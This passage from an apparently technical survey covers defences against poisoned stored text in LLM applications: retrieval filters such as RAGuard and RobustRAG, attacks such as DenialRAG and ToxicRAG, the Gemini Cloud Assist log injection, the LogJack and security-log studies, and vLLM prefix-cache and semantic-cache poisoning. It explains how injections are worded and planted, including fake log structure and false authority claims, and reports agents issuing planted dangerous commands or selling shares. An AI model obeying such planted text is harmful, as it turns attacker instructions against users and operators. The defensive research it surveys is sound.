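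Finally, some writes bypass the check. Bulk imports, restored backups and direct edits to memory files may use different code from the upload form. The skill channel that Dash and colleagues describe had no content inspection before the agent saved a procedure, and HERMES can revise a saved skill after using it, building each new version around any planted step. Checking only the first version would miss harmful material added in a later revision. One missed route can do serious harm when many users or agents share a store, as in Cisco's MemoryTrap attack. The most reliable approach is to put the check inside the service that owns the store, give no other program write access, and treat each update as a new write.

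## Checking stored text when it is retrieved

A read-side check can examine a stored ticket together with the question and the other retrieved passages, and it runs the latest version of the detector. If a security team learns of a new attack wording in March, it can update the detector and catch that wording when a ticket from January is retrieved. With a write-side check, the team would have to rescan the whole store.

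### From the search to the prompt

When a customer asks why her invoice export fails, an application that normally gives the model five passages should fetch more, perhaps fifteen, so that it can drop some and still have enough.

The application should apply access rules during this search, because forbidden passages removed afterwards may already have taken most of the fifteen places. A rule that kept each customer's tickets private would have stopped the planted ticket from reaching anyone else. But it would also remove much of the useful evidence, since support teams share old tickets to help solve new ones. A narrower rule could allow descriptions of faults from tickets but addresses only from official documents.

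Next, the application inspects each remaining passage. It can run the same detectors as before storage, plus tests that take the user's question into account. Some applications also fetch the chunks next to each hit to give the model more context. They should do this before the inspection, or those chunks will reach the prompt unchecked.

The application then compares the passages with one another. Two passages that give different diagnostics addresses deserve attention even if each looks harmless alone, and so does a group of near-copies. CleanBase's search for cliques could look for such groups among these fifteen passages as well as in a whole collection.

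The application drops passages that clearly fail the check and either drops or marks the doubtful ones. A mark such as "unverified customer text" helps only if it affects how the model treats the passage. The application then builds the prompt from exactly the text it checked, with each passage's origin beside it, and scans the whole prompt again, because an instruction split between two tickets may become readable only when the passages are combined. If too few passages remain, the application can search again or tell the customer that it has no reliable answer.

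### Filtering by the answer each passage produces

A planted passage is supposed to produce a particular answer, so a small, cheap model can be made to produce that answer before the main model reads anything. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter called FilterRAG on this idea. For each retrieved passage d, the small model reads the question q and that passage alone, and writes an answer a. The filter then finds the words in the passage that match words in the question or the answer, counting close synonyms as matches, and computes

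frequency density = (occurrences in d of words matching q or a) / (number of different words in d)

The filter divides the number of matching words in a passage by the number of different words, and drops the passage if the score is 0.2 or more. A planted passage tends to have a high share of matching words because it has to resemble the question to be retrieved and also has to state the false answer. A passage with 18 matches among 60 different words scores 0.30, so the filter drops it. A longer troubleshooting note with 18 matches among 150 different words scores 0.12 and stays.

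Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG. Each question came with four passages, two of them planted, and the system passed at most two to the main model. On MS-MARCO, a collection of web search questions, with GPT-4 as the main model, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 82.4% to 9.0%. The system answered 84.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.1% with a clean database and no filter. The loss was larger with LLaMA-3 as the main model. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from more than one document, accuracy was 53.6% with the filter and 66.5% with a clean database.

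The threshold has a large effect on both attack success and accuracy. In the MS-MARCO test, lowering it to 0.1 cut attack success to 5.0% but also cut accuracy to 62.4%, because the filter removed many clean passages. Raising it to 0.3 increased attack success to 20.0%. A second version, which gives a trained classifier the density score and three other measurements, usually kept accuracy higher.

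A good help page often repeats the customer's question and answers it in one line, so it has the same profile as a planted passage. Edemacu and colleagues did not test the filter on an unpoisoned database, so their results don't show how much it would reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

### RAGuard: more candidates and a test of each half

RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, designed, retrieves three times as many texts as the model will read, normally fifteen for a final five. It splits each text into two halves and computes f, the logarithm of perplexity, for each half with the small model GPT-2. It then applies three tests:

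- The difference f(first half) − f(second half) is unusually high or low, which suggests that someone has joined two kinds of text.
- The larger of the two values is unusually high, which catches texts where both halves are odd and the difference is small.
- The text is unusually similar to the question.

A text counts as "unusual" if it would fall among the most extreme 2.5% of a random sample of 1,000 texts from the database. The difference test rejects texts at both ends of the range, so the tests together could reject up to about 10% of ordinary texts. RAGuard removes any text that fails a test and passes the five best remaining texts to the model.

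As written, the similarity test would reject almost everything, because a retriever returns the texts closest to the question out of millions, and nearly all of them would be among the top 2.5% of a random sample. The reported false positive rates are far too low for that, so the implementation must set the threshold in some other way, and a team copying the method would have to work out how.

With five planted PoisonedRAG texts per question, RAGuard missed 3.2% to 7.7% of them, depending on the collection. With no attack, it removed 2.3% to 6.3% of harmless texts. It raised answer accuracy under attack from zero to between 97.3% and 99.9%. Edemacu and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 83.1% on one of the same collections, Natural Questions, with the same main model and a clean database, so the two studies' accuracy scores are not comparable.

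The experiments on RAGuard's separate parts are also hard to interpret. On MS-MARCO, a version with only the difference and similarity tests flagged 46.0% of harmless texts, while the full version flagged 3.9%. Adding another reason to flag a text can't lower the number flagged if the thresholds stay the same. The versions must therefore have used different thresholds, so the comparison can't show how much each test contributes.

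Cheng and colleagues tested two attacks meant to evade RAGuard. In one, GPT-4 wrote the planted texts, and RAGuard missed 4.3% to 7.7% of them. In the other, people rewrote the texts by hand, and RAGuard missed 0.8% to 2.3%, fewer than before the rewriting. Neither attack used the filter's scores to search for text that would pass, so both are weaker than the adaptive attack that defeated CleanBase.

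### The AV Filter: which passage the answer depends on

When a model generates each word of an answer, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the words it has already read. If one planted passage overrides nine legitimate ones, the model probably gave it far more attention than the others. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) bases its Attention-Variance Filter, or AV Filter, on this difference.

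The filter adds up the attention from the answer to each passage and converts the totals to percentages. One version counts all the words in a passage, and others count only the five or ten that get the most attention, so that long passages don't score higher just because of their length. Models tend to give more attention to whatever comes last, so the filter then sorts the passages by score. It measures the variance of the percentages and, if the variance exceeds 26.2, removes the top passage and measures again. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the operator expects an attacker to control.

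With ten passages, an even split gives each one 10% of the attention. If one passage gets 10 + x percent and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is x²/9, which exceeds the filter's threshold of 26.2 when x is above about 15.4. A single passage can therefore receive roughly a quarter of the attention before the filter acts. At 30%, the variance is about 44 and the filter removes the passage.

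The filter needs access to the model's internals, which GPT-4o doesn't expose, so Choudhary and colleagues computed attention for it with a smaller open model, Mistral-7B. Their procedure recomputes attention after sorting and after each removal, and the model must then answer again from the remaining passages, although they describe the method as needing no extra runs of the model.

The method also assumes that most passages are benign, and that the benign passages agree on the answer and include at least two that support it. If only one page of the manual contains the correct diagnostics address, the answer is likely to depend heavily on that page, so the filter may remove it.

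Choudhary and colleagues tested what an attacker with full knowledge could do by optimising planted passages to produce the false answer while keeping attention even. These attacks succeeded in up to 35% of cases in tests with 20 questions per collection. The attacker needed access to the model and the other retrieved passages, and up to 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) of computing per question. Choudhary and colleagues call this impractical at scale, which is fair for an attacker with thousands of targets, but three hours is not much computing for an attacker whose only target is one company's payment address.

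### RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a 2024 design, limits how much a planted passage can do without trying to identify it. In its keyword version, the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, reading only that passage. The system collects keywords from those answers, discards the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A planted passage can control the answer based on it, but it can't make the model ignore the other passages, because the model never reads them together.

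Imagine ten passages retrieved for the question of where to send diagnostics files. Six give the official address, three say nothing about it, and the planted ticket gives the attacker's:

| Answer from one passage | Votes |
|---|---|
| Official address | 6 |
| No answer | 3 |
| Attacker's address | 1 |

If the system requires at least two votes, it drops the attacker's address. More planted tickets can change the result, especially if each pushes an honest one out of the top ten. With two planted tickets, the attacker could lose the vote 5 to 2. With three, the attacker could lose 4 to 3, and with four, the attacker wins 4 to 3.

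Now the customer asks whether she can export her invoices as a spreadsheet. Her account record says she is on the Basic plan, and a manual page says the Basic plan exports only PDFs. A model that reads both can answer no. A model that reads only the account record doesn't know what the plan includes, and one that reads only the manual page doesn't know which plan she has. If the planted ticket says that spreadsheet export works once she has emailed her latest file to a certain address, the votes are:

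| Answer from one passage | Votes |
|---|---|
| No, her plan exports only PDFs | 0 |
| No answer | 9 |
| Yes, after emailing the file | 1 |

If the system requires at least two votes, it gives no answer even though the evidence was there, but without a minimum the attacker wins with a single vote. Choudhary and colleagues make the same objection to isolating passages, and report that on HotpotQA the AV Filter allowed fewer successful attacks than RobustRAG's keyword version in every setting they tried.

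Their main tests compare the two defences on equal terms, with one planted passage among ten. The table shows their results for questions about recent news. The AV Filter figures are for the version that counts all the words.

| Main model | Defence | Correct answers, no attack | Success of a planted instruction | Success of PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 72.0% | 26.6% | 23.4% |
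| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 56.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| | AV Filter | 64.0% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 | None | 61.0% | 88.2% | 17.2% |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 57.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| | AV Filter | 56.0% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | None | 69.8% | 33.4% | 26.6% |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 64.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| | AV Filter | 63.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks. On Mistral-7B, the AV Filter lost half as much accuracy as RobustRAG, but on GPT-4o, the strongest of these models, RobustRAG did slightly better on all three measures. The test also favoured the AV Filter, because the filter was allowed to remove one passage in ten and the attacker had planted exactly one.

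Neither defence can be expected to work when there are as many planted passages as honest ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, planted five PoisonedRAG documents for each question in a system that retrieved ten. RobustRAG reduced attack success from 80.0% to 54.0% on Natural Questions, but only from 89.5% to 86.0% on HotpotQA. It also lowered accuracy without an attack, from 59.5% to 38.5% on Natural Questions and from 34.5% to 26.5% on HotpotQA.

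Kim and colleagues propose a filter called GMTP. It finds the words that contribute most to a document's similarity with the question, hides them, and has a small model guess them. Words that an attacker's program inserted to raise the similarity are hard to guess. GMTP cut attack success on Natural Questions to 3.5% and lowered accuracy by only three points, but it relies on the attacker's text containing such unnatural words.

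### Attacks that need only one fluent passage

Many filters work only if the planted text is repeated, oddly worded or both. Two attacks published in August and September 2026 use a single passage of ordinary prose for each question.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an attack passage that names the correct answer and presents it as a mistake. Earlier attacks mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, for fear of reminding the model of it. To make a system say that a season of the series *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes instead of the correct 23, the passage states that there are 24, calls 23 a common misconception that arose because older summaries counted the two-part finale once, and cites production records. The attacker puts the question at the start of the passage to help retrieval. The whole passage has at most 100 words, and the attacker needs no access to the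 retriever or the model.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences on 100 questions from each of three collections, using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Besides RobustRAG, they tested Paraphrase, which rewrites the question before retrieval; InstructRAG, which tells the model to be sceptical; TrustRAG, which removes passages that conflict with the model's knowledge or with other passages; and AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the passages with what it already knows. The table gives DenialRAG's success rate against each defence, averaged here over the three collections.

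| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 85.0% | 73.7% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| Paraphrase | 81.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% | 60.0% | 46.3% |
| InstructRAG | 87.3% | 48.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| TrustRAG | 55.7% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 26.0% |
| RobustRAG | 23.7% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| AstuteRAG | 79.3% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 8.0% | 51.3% |

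RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection, as the voting example would suggest for one planted passage among five. Its remaining failure rate hardly depended on the attack. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, five quite different attacks each succeeded in 34% to 39% of cases. Some of these successes may therefore be RobustRAG's own mistakes or an effect of the scoring, which counted any response that contained the false answer, even one that rejected it. Edemacu and colleagues, who also searched for the false answer in the response, recorded an attack success rate of 31% for LLaMA-3 on HotpotQA with no planted text. Running each defence on a clean database would have shown how often responses were counted as successes without an attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't measure lost accuracy either, and a system that refused every question would have scored 0%, the best possible result, in their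 test.

The other defences depend much more on the model. AstuteRAG worked best on GPT-5.2, probably because that model could already answer many of the questions. It would probably help much less with a company's diagnostics address, which is unlikely to be in any public model's training data. TrustRAG helped every model, but it flagged between 20.5% and 47.2% of harmless texts when Cheng and colleagues ran it without an attack.

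Retrieving more passages did little to weaken the DenialRAG attack. When Zhurekbay and colleagues added 19 clean passages to a context that had held only the planted one, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% on Mistral-7B and fell from 86% to 83% on LLaMA-3.1. The extra candidates retrieved in a design like RAGuard can replace the passages its filter removes, but they don't protect the model from a planted passage that gets through.

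Newer models resisted DenialRAG better, but not all similar attacks. On GPT-5.5 without defences, DenialRAG succeeded in about 40% of cases, while CorruptRAG, an older attack that presents the correct answer as out of date, succeeded in 69% to 91%. A model can't easily use its own knowledge to reject a claim that something has changed since its training, such as the false statement in the support ticket that the diagnostics address changed in March.

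*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate story about how the answer changed. A language model writes a passage of up to 220 words that acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists up to fifteen institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. A second step checks whether a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer, and revises the passage if it doesn't. Against four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 86–91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO.

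The first two results come from very small indexes. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the retriever returned was planted, presumably much of it to target other questions. The MS-MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 clean passages. The retriever returned a planted passage for 66% of those questions and the attack succeeded for about 62%, so the attack nearly always succeeded when a planted passage reached the model.

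Lu and colleagues tested no defences, and DenialRAG's tests included only RobustRAG from the four methods described above. How the methods would fare in the remaining cases is a matter of inference:

- **FilterRAG** might catch DenialRAG, whose short passage repeats the question and the false answer. ToxicRAG's long list of institutions adds many different words, which lowers the frequency density.
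- **RAGuard** would have little use for its perplexity tests, since both attacks use fluent prose. Its similarity test might catch DenialRAG because the passage begins with the question, but ToxicRAG has no such prefix.
- **The AV Filter** is probably the best placed of the three, since it assumes a single influential passage and can ignore length. It would still struggle when few honest passages contain the right answer.
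- **RobustRAG** should reduce ToxicRAG to one vote as well, as long as several honest passages answer the question on their own.

These experiments also all measure short factual answers. None gave the model an email tool, so they don't show whether the same filters would stop a passage that leaves the answer correct but gets the model to take an extra action.

### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

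Web developers have faced a similar choice between handling malicious text when it is stored and when it is read back. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing code, the site saves it, and each later visitor's browser runs it. The standard remedy is to encode the comment when the site displays it. For instance, the site replaces the angle bracket that opens a piece of code with a sequence that the browser shows as a bracket but doesn't treat as the start of code.

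Developers do this at display because the right encoding depends on where the text will appear. The same comment needs one encoding in the body of a page, another inside a link and a third inside a script. Developers who encoded it before storage would have to guess where it would appear, and visitors would see strange symbols wherever the guess was wrong. For language models, this part of the comparison favours checking text when it is read back. The planted ticket is a nuisance to an engineer who reads it on a screen but a danger to an agent that can send email, and the code that retrieves the ticket is the only place to check which of them will get it.

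The comparison fails because browsers recognise code by specific characters, and language models have no such markers for instructions. Replacing those characters stops a browser from running text as code, but no known encoding keeps a ticket readable while guaranteeing that a model won't follow instructions in it. Web developers can therefore store hostile text and neutralise it when it is displayed, whereas a read-side check for a language model has to judge the text and will sometimes be wrong. This weakens the case for checking text only when it is read.

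### Cost, delay, lost evidence and unchecked paths

A read-side check adds work to every request. With ten passages, RobustRAG's keyword version makes eleven model calls, one for each passage and one for the final answer, where an undefended system makes one. FilterRAG calls its small model once for every candidate. An application can run these calls in parallel so that the customer waits only for the slowest one, but the company still pays for each. RAGuard needs less computation because it uses GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and Cheng and colleagues report only a slight increase in running time.

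Some of this work can be done before the text is stored. RAGuard's perplexity tests don't use the question, so an application could compute their scores in advance, save them with the text, and recompute them only when the detector changes. The similarity test, FilterRAG's answers and the AV Filter's attention scores depend on the question, so an application can reuse them only if someone asks the same question again.

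Developers are also tempted to let a passage through when its check times out and a customer is waiting. As with a failed check before storage, it is safer to hold the text back, even though the answer will be poorer.

False alarms do the most harm when few stored texts contain the answer. If RAGuard removes 5% of harmless texts, the chance that it removes at least one of fifteen is about 54%, but another text can usually take its place. When only one manual page holds the answer, nothing can replace it if the AV Filter removes it or RobustRAG outvotes it. An application can skip these checks for documents from a controlled official source, provided that it protects the origin labels and customers can't write to that source.

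A read-side check also protects only the code that calls it. The support agent may have one tool that searches tickets by meaning and another that opens a ticket by its number. If the check is in the search code, the agent can find a ticket number in an email, open the ticket with the other tool and read the text unchecked. A nightly job that summarises new tickets may read the database directly, and an agent that another team adds later may do the same. As with writes, the service that owns the store should run the check, and models and their tools should have no other way to read the text.

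## Logs and caches

If a company holds back a support ticket, it loses the use of one old ticket. Leaving text out of a log is much more harmful, because a log records what happened, including attacks, and deleting hostile text destroys evidence. It matters much less for a cache, since an application that refuses to save a suspicious entry can usually just call the model again.

### From a request header to a log summary

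An attacker can get text into a log without access to the logging system. Browsers send a User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the browser, with each page request. The sender can put any text in this header, and servers commonly log it. When a user's input makes an application fail, the application also often copies that input into the error message it logs.

*The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant in Google's cloud console that explains log entries. Researchers sent a request to a mock victim's cloud service with an injection in the User-Agent header, and Google's logging system saved it. They then played the victim, opening the log viewer and asking Gemini to explain the entry.

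The application gave Gemini the log entry as structured text, with quotation marks and braces around the fields. The planted header began with a quotation mark and two closing braces, so the instructions after them seemed to be outside the entry. Gemini followed those instructions and put a phishing link in its summary. The console showed only part of the prompt, so a victim would have had to open "Additional prompt details" to see the injection.

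A general question about recent errors could also have made the assistant fetch the entry. Tenable suggests that an injection could have made the assistant collect sensitive information from the cloud records it had access to, but the researchers demonstrated only the phishing link.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes a problem that Tenable reported in December 2024 and that Google said in March 2025 it had fixed. Log summaries now show web addresses as plain text instead of clickable links, which makes phishing harder however the attacker words the injection. But the fix acts on the model's output, so a hostile header can still enter the prompt and could produce a summary that wrongly tells an engineer to ignore an attack.

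### Keeping the evidence and giving the model a copy

Suppose an attacker sends a request that tries to break into a company's database, and adds a note telling any model that reads the log to call the request harmless. A write-side check that rejects the whole log entry leaves no record of the attempted break-in. If the check deletes only the note, investigators lose evidence that the attacker tried to mislead the company's tools. They may also need the note's exact text to find other requests from the same attacker.

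The alternative is to keep two copies. The logging service first saves every entry unchanged in a raw record, which a few investigators can read and no model can. A separate program then prepares a copy for the model:

- It keeps only the fields that the model's task requires. A model that counts errors per hour doesn't need the User-Agent header.
- It limits the length of each field and escapes characters that have a structural meaning. In JSON, a common log format, a quotation mark inside a field gets a backslash in front of it so that it doesn't close the field.
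- It attaches an origin label to each field. The server writes the time and the status code, for example, but an outsider writes the User-Agent header.
- It replaces text that a detector flags with a short notice and the number of the raw entry, so that an investigator can look it up.

With this arrangement, a false alarm takes some context away from the model but loses no evidence. When the team improves its detector, it can also rebuild the model's copy from the raw record.

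Escaping would have kept Tenable's header inside its field for any program that reads JSON, but a model may still follow instructions inside a properly closed field. The raw record is protected only if agents can't reach it another way, such as through a tool that runs database queries.

### LogJack: planted commands that look like repair instructions

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. The benchmark has 32 attack payloads and 10 harmless entries, stored as real resources on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. A typical attack reports a permissions error and gives a "resolution" with an invented procedure number and a command that grants broad powers. Eight models could read the logs and issue commands, but the test program intercepted the commands before they ran. With each prompt, each model faced every payload five times, for a total of 160 attack trials.

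The table shows the results when the prompt said that the agent could investigate and fix problems. The first column counts trials in which the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

| Model | Issued the planted command verbatim | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
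| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in no trials with harmless entries, so the attacks seem to have affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials, but did so about as often after harmless entries, so this is weak evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. These counts depend on pattern-matching rules for identifying dangerous commands, which Shah had not validated.

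Adding an instruction not to carry out fixes lowered verbatim execution to 30.0% for Llama and to below 2% for every other model. The entry's wording also mattered. GPT-4o resisted an entry containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials, but in all five trials with an entry that cited an invented procedure, it issued the command.

Shah also ran the logs through several guardrails, which recorded their verdicts without blocking anything. Azure's Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, the one with "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless entry. AWS Bedrock's guardrail has no score because the logs reached the models as tool results, which it does not inspect. Shah's conclusion that log formatting defeats the guardrails of all three cloud companies is therefore too broad.

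According to Shah, the guardrails detected the same payloads when they appeared without the surrounding timestamps, severity levels and service names. If so, an application should scan each field from an outsider before it builds the log entry. The detector would then receive only the suspicious words instead of a long entry of mostly ordinary technical text.

This is a reasonable idea, but LogJack doesn't prove it would work in deployment. Shah gives no detection rates for the isolated payloads and no false positive rate for harmless fields, which can also contain commands and error messages. An attacker who expects the check can put fake timestamps and procedure numbers inside the field, so that the payload again looks like an ordinary log entry. Some LogJack attacks split a command across several lines, so a scan of one piece at a time could miss them. Logs from other companies' software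 often arrive as finished text, with no record of which words came from a user. A team should scan both the raw field and the finished entry where it can, and measure the results on its own logs.

### *Poisoning the Watchtower*: when a stronger defence does worse

LogJack's agents could take actions, but a model that only reports on logs can also do harm if it hides an attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) generated artificial security logs and added an injection to one field of each malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by then, classified entries as harmful or harmless, summarised them, and recommended what to do. Each combination of task, attack and defence included 120 malicious entries.

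The injections took four forms. The first was a direct override, a command to ignore the model's instructions. The second was a false claim of authority, such as a statement that a security administrator had approved the entry. The third was fake structure that imitated the end of the log and added a "final" harmless verdict. The fourth was an instruction made to look like encoded text.

Pandey and Bhujang compared a plain prompt with three defences. "Structured" put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. "Sanitised" added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. "Constrained" used the structured prompt without that filter and limited the output to fixed labels or sentences. The average rate of successful injection was 26.6% with the plain prompt, 17.3% with "structured", 13.2% with "sanitised" and 11.8% with "constrained".

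These averages include two attacks that had little or no effect: imitating encoded text, which never worked, and direct overrides, which rarely did. Without them, the average is 50.5% with the plain prompt and 23.5% with constrained output. The table gives the results for the two remaining attacks.

| Task and attack | Plain | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
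| Classification, fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, fake structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, fake structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

In the clearest reversal, constrained output raised the success rate of false authority against the structured classifier from 15% to 33%. The rise from 15% to 22% with the phrase filter could be chance, since the main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, but the rise to 33% is harder to explain that way. Pandey and Bhujang point out that limiting the output can't stop the model from reading the false claim first. This explains why the limit might not help, but hardly why it would make things worse. Perhaps the fixed choice turned hesitant answers into "benign", although the experiment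 didn't test this.

With the plain prompt, fake structure succeeded in 96% of cases, but the summaries almost never called the entry benign. They left the attack out, played it down or said no action was needed. A monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

These results come from one model and artificial logs, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They do show that adding a defence can make a particular attack more successful, so a team has to test each defence on the task it will protect. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping raw fields, keeping a record of where each field came from, and requiring the model to cite the fields that support any verdict that an entry is harmless. An application with origin labels could then reject a verdict that relied only on text the sender wrote. The experiments didn't test that rule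 or the two-copy design.

### Which caches can carry an injection to another request

Applications use several kinds of cache, and they differ in how hostile text can pass from one request to another.

| Cache | What the application reuses | How an injection can affect another request |
|---|---|---|
| Response cache with exact keys | The answer to an identical request | The key leaves out something that shaped the answer, such as a retrieved ticket |
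| Semantic cache | The answer to a similar question | The attacker's question matches another user's, who then gets the attacker's answer |
| Cache of retrieved or tool text | A web page, search result or tool output | The hostile text enters another prompt, even if the original source has since changed |
| Cache of internal computation | The model's intermediate results for part of a prompt | Two different texts get the same key, or the cache accepts texts that are merely similar |
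| Verdict cache | A guardrail's decision to pass or block a text | A wrong "pass" lets the same text through again |

An exact key is usually a hash, a short code computed from the request. If the key covers everything that affects the answer, an attacker can't make a different request match it without a hash collision. But suppose the application computes the key from only the customer's question. The planted ticket shapes the first answer about failed invoice exports, and the next customer who asks in the same words gets that answer from the cache. The application doesn't retrieve the ticket again, so no read-side check on it runs. Deleting the ticket doesn't delete the cached answer either.

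The key should therefore also cover the customer's permissions, the conversation so far, and the identity and version of every retrieved passage. The application must then retrieve passages before it looks in the cache, but a match still lets it skip generating an answer.

Cached web pages and tool results go back into a prompt, so they need the same checks at read time as any other stored text. An expiry time caps how long a malicious copy can stay in the cache after someone corrects the source.

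A prefix cache stores the intermediate results a model computed for the start of a prompt, so that later prompts with the same start can reuse them. Reusing the results should have the same effect as computing them again, so ordinary reuse doesn't carry one user's instructions into another user's request. That can happen, however, if two different texts get the same cache key.

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) attacked the prefix cache of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The version they tested identified blocks of text with a hash function not designed to resist deliberate collisions. In about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for roughly $0.05, they found padding that gave a malicious block the same key as a block of a known system prompt. When a request with the genuine prompt arrived, vLLM reused the results for the malicious block. The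 prompt contained the date, so its key changed each day, which gave the attacker a chance to cache the malicious block before the genuine one.

vLLM's developers added an option to include a random value in the keys, and later an option to use SHA-256, a hash function for which finding such a collision is practically impossible. These fixes don't help designs that deliberately reuse internal results for similar prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, rebuilt one such design and made users' questions match planted entries in 80.4% to 85.8% of cases.

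There is much less research on verdict caches. The closest evidence also comes from Wu, Ying and colleagues, who had a model review code for malicious packages. After they submitted harmless code with the same cache key as some malicious code, the review no longer flagged the malicious code. In an image test, they stretched a photo of a dog until the model couldn't recognise it. vLLM's cache key ignored the image's dimensions, so vLLM reused the stretched photo's cached results for the original, which then passed a filter meant to block dogs.

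Both attacks reused the model's processing of an input rather than a saved verdict, but a verdict cache with weak keys would have the same problem. Its keys should include the exact text or file, the version of the detector, and whether an engineer or an agent will read the text. Without the detector's version in the key, an improved detector would have no effect on texts that already have a saved verdict.

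### How an attacker poisons a semantic cache

A semantic cache turns each question into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold, often 0.8, the cache returns the earlier answer without calling the main model.

Suppose an attacker asks the support system why an invoice export fails, and also asks it to print a sentence telling the reader to email their latest invoice to a certain address. The model prints the sentence, and the application caches it with the attacker's question. When a customer later asks about failed exports, the cache matches their question to the attacker's and returns the planted sentence. The attacker controls the whole prompt, so the prompt doesn't need suspicious phrases that override someone else's instructions.

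*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested cache poisoning attacks on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and on cloud caches that the researchers configured. An attacker who didn't know how the system worked inside succeeded in 76–87% of attempts on AWS, 85–91% on Azure and 77–93% on Alibaba, depending on the type of prompt. In a separate GPTCache test, an average of 95.7% of rephrased questions also received the planted answer.

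These figures don't measure the share of users an attacker would reach. Entries in the cloud tests expired after ten seconds, which is Alibaba's default and which Wu, Wang and colleagues chose for the other two. An attacker would therefore have to keep replanting the entry, and answers to other users' similar questions can displace it or stop the application from saving it. But GPTCache has an option that skips the lookup and still saves the new answer, so an attacker can plant an entry even when a legitimate one is already cached. An application shouldn't let its users set that option.

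The attacker's prompt can also be about a different subject from the question it targets. Zhang and colleagues added optimised strings to unrelated prompts until the prompts' embeddings matched that of a target question. The most successful version of their attack on GPTCache returned a planted entry for 86.9% of the targeted questions. In a demonstration on a financial agent, a customer's question about market news matched a planted entry containing a tool call to sell 5,000 shares, and the agent placed the order from the customer's account. An action-side check must therefore inspect tool calls that come from a cache as well as those the model has just proposed.

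False matches can become more likely when a semantic cache includes retrieved passages in the text it embeds. When Wu, Ying and colleagues tested such a system, the average similarity between queries in their attack test rose from about 0.77 to 0.83, probably because so much of the embedded text was now the same. A semantic cache should therefore compare questions by similarity but require an exact match between their lists of passages.

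### Checks on the prompt, the cached answer and a fresh answer

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user's entry from reaching another. Zhang and colleagues point out that this also loses much of the benefit of caching, since one person rarely asks the same thing twice. For the support system, a separate cache for each customer company would be a compromise, although an attacker inside a company could still poison that company's cache.

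Another option is to screen prompts before saving them. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall R (the share of attacks that the check flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale where a perfect check scores 1, perplexity screening averaged 0.37, a group of three injection classifiers 0.50, and a test that paraphrased each prompt 0.53. The classifiers caught at least 95% of prompts that used standard injection wording, but only about a third of plain requests to print the attacker's text and 0% to 32% of prompts that supplied false background information.

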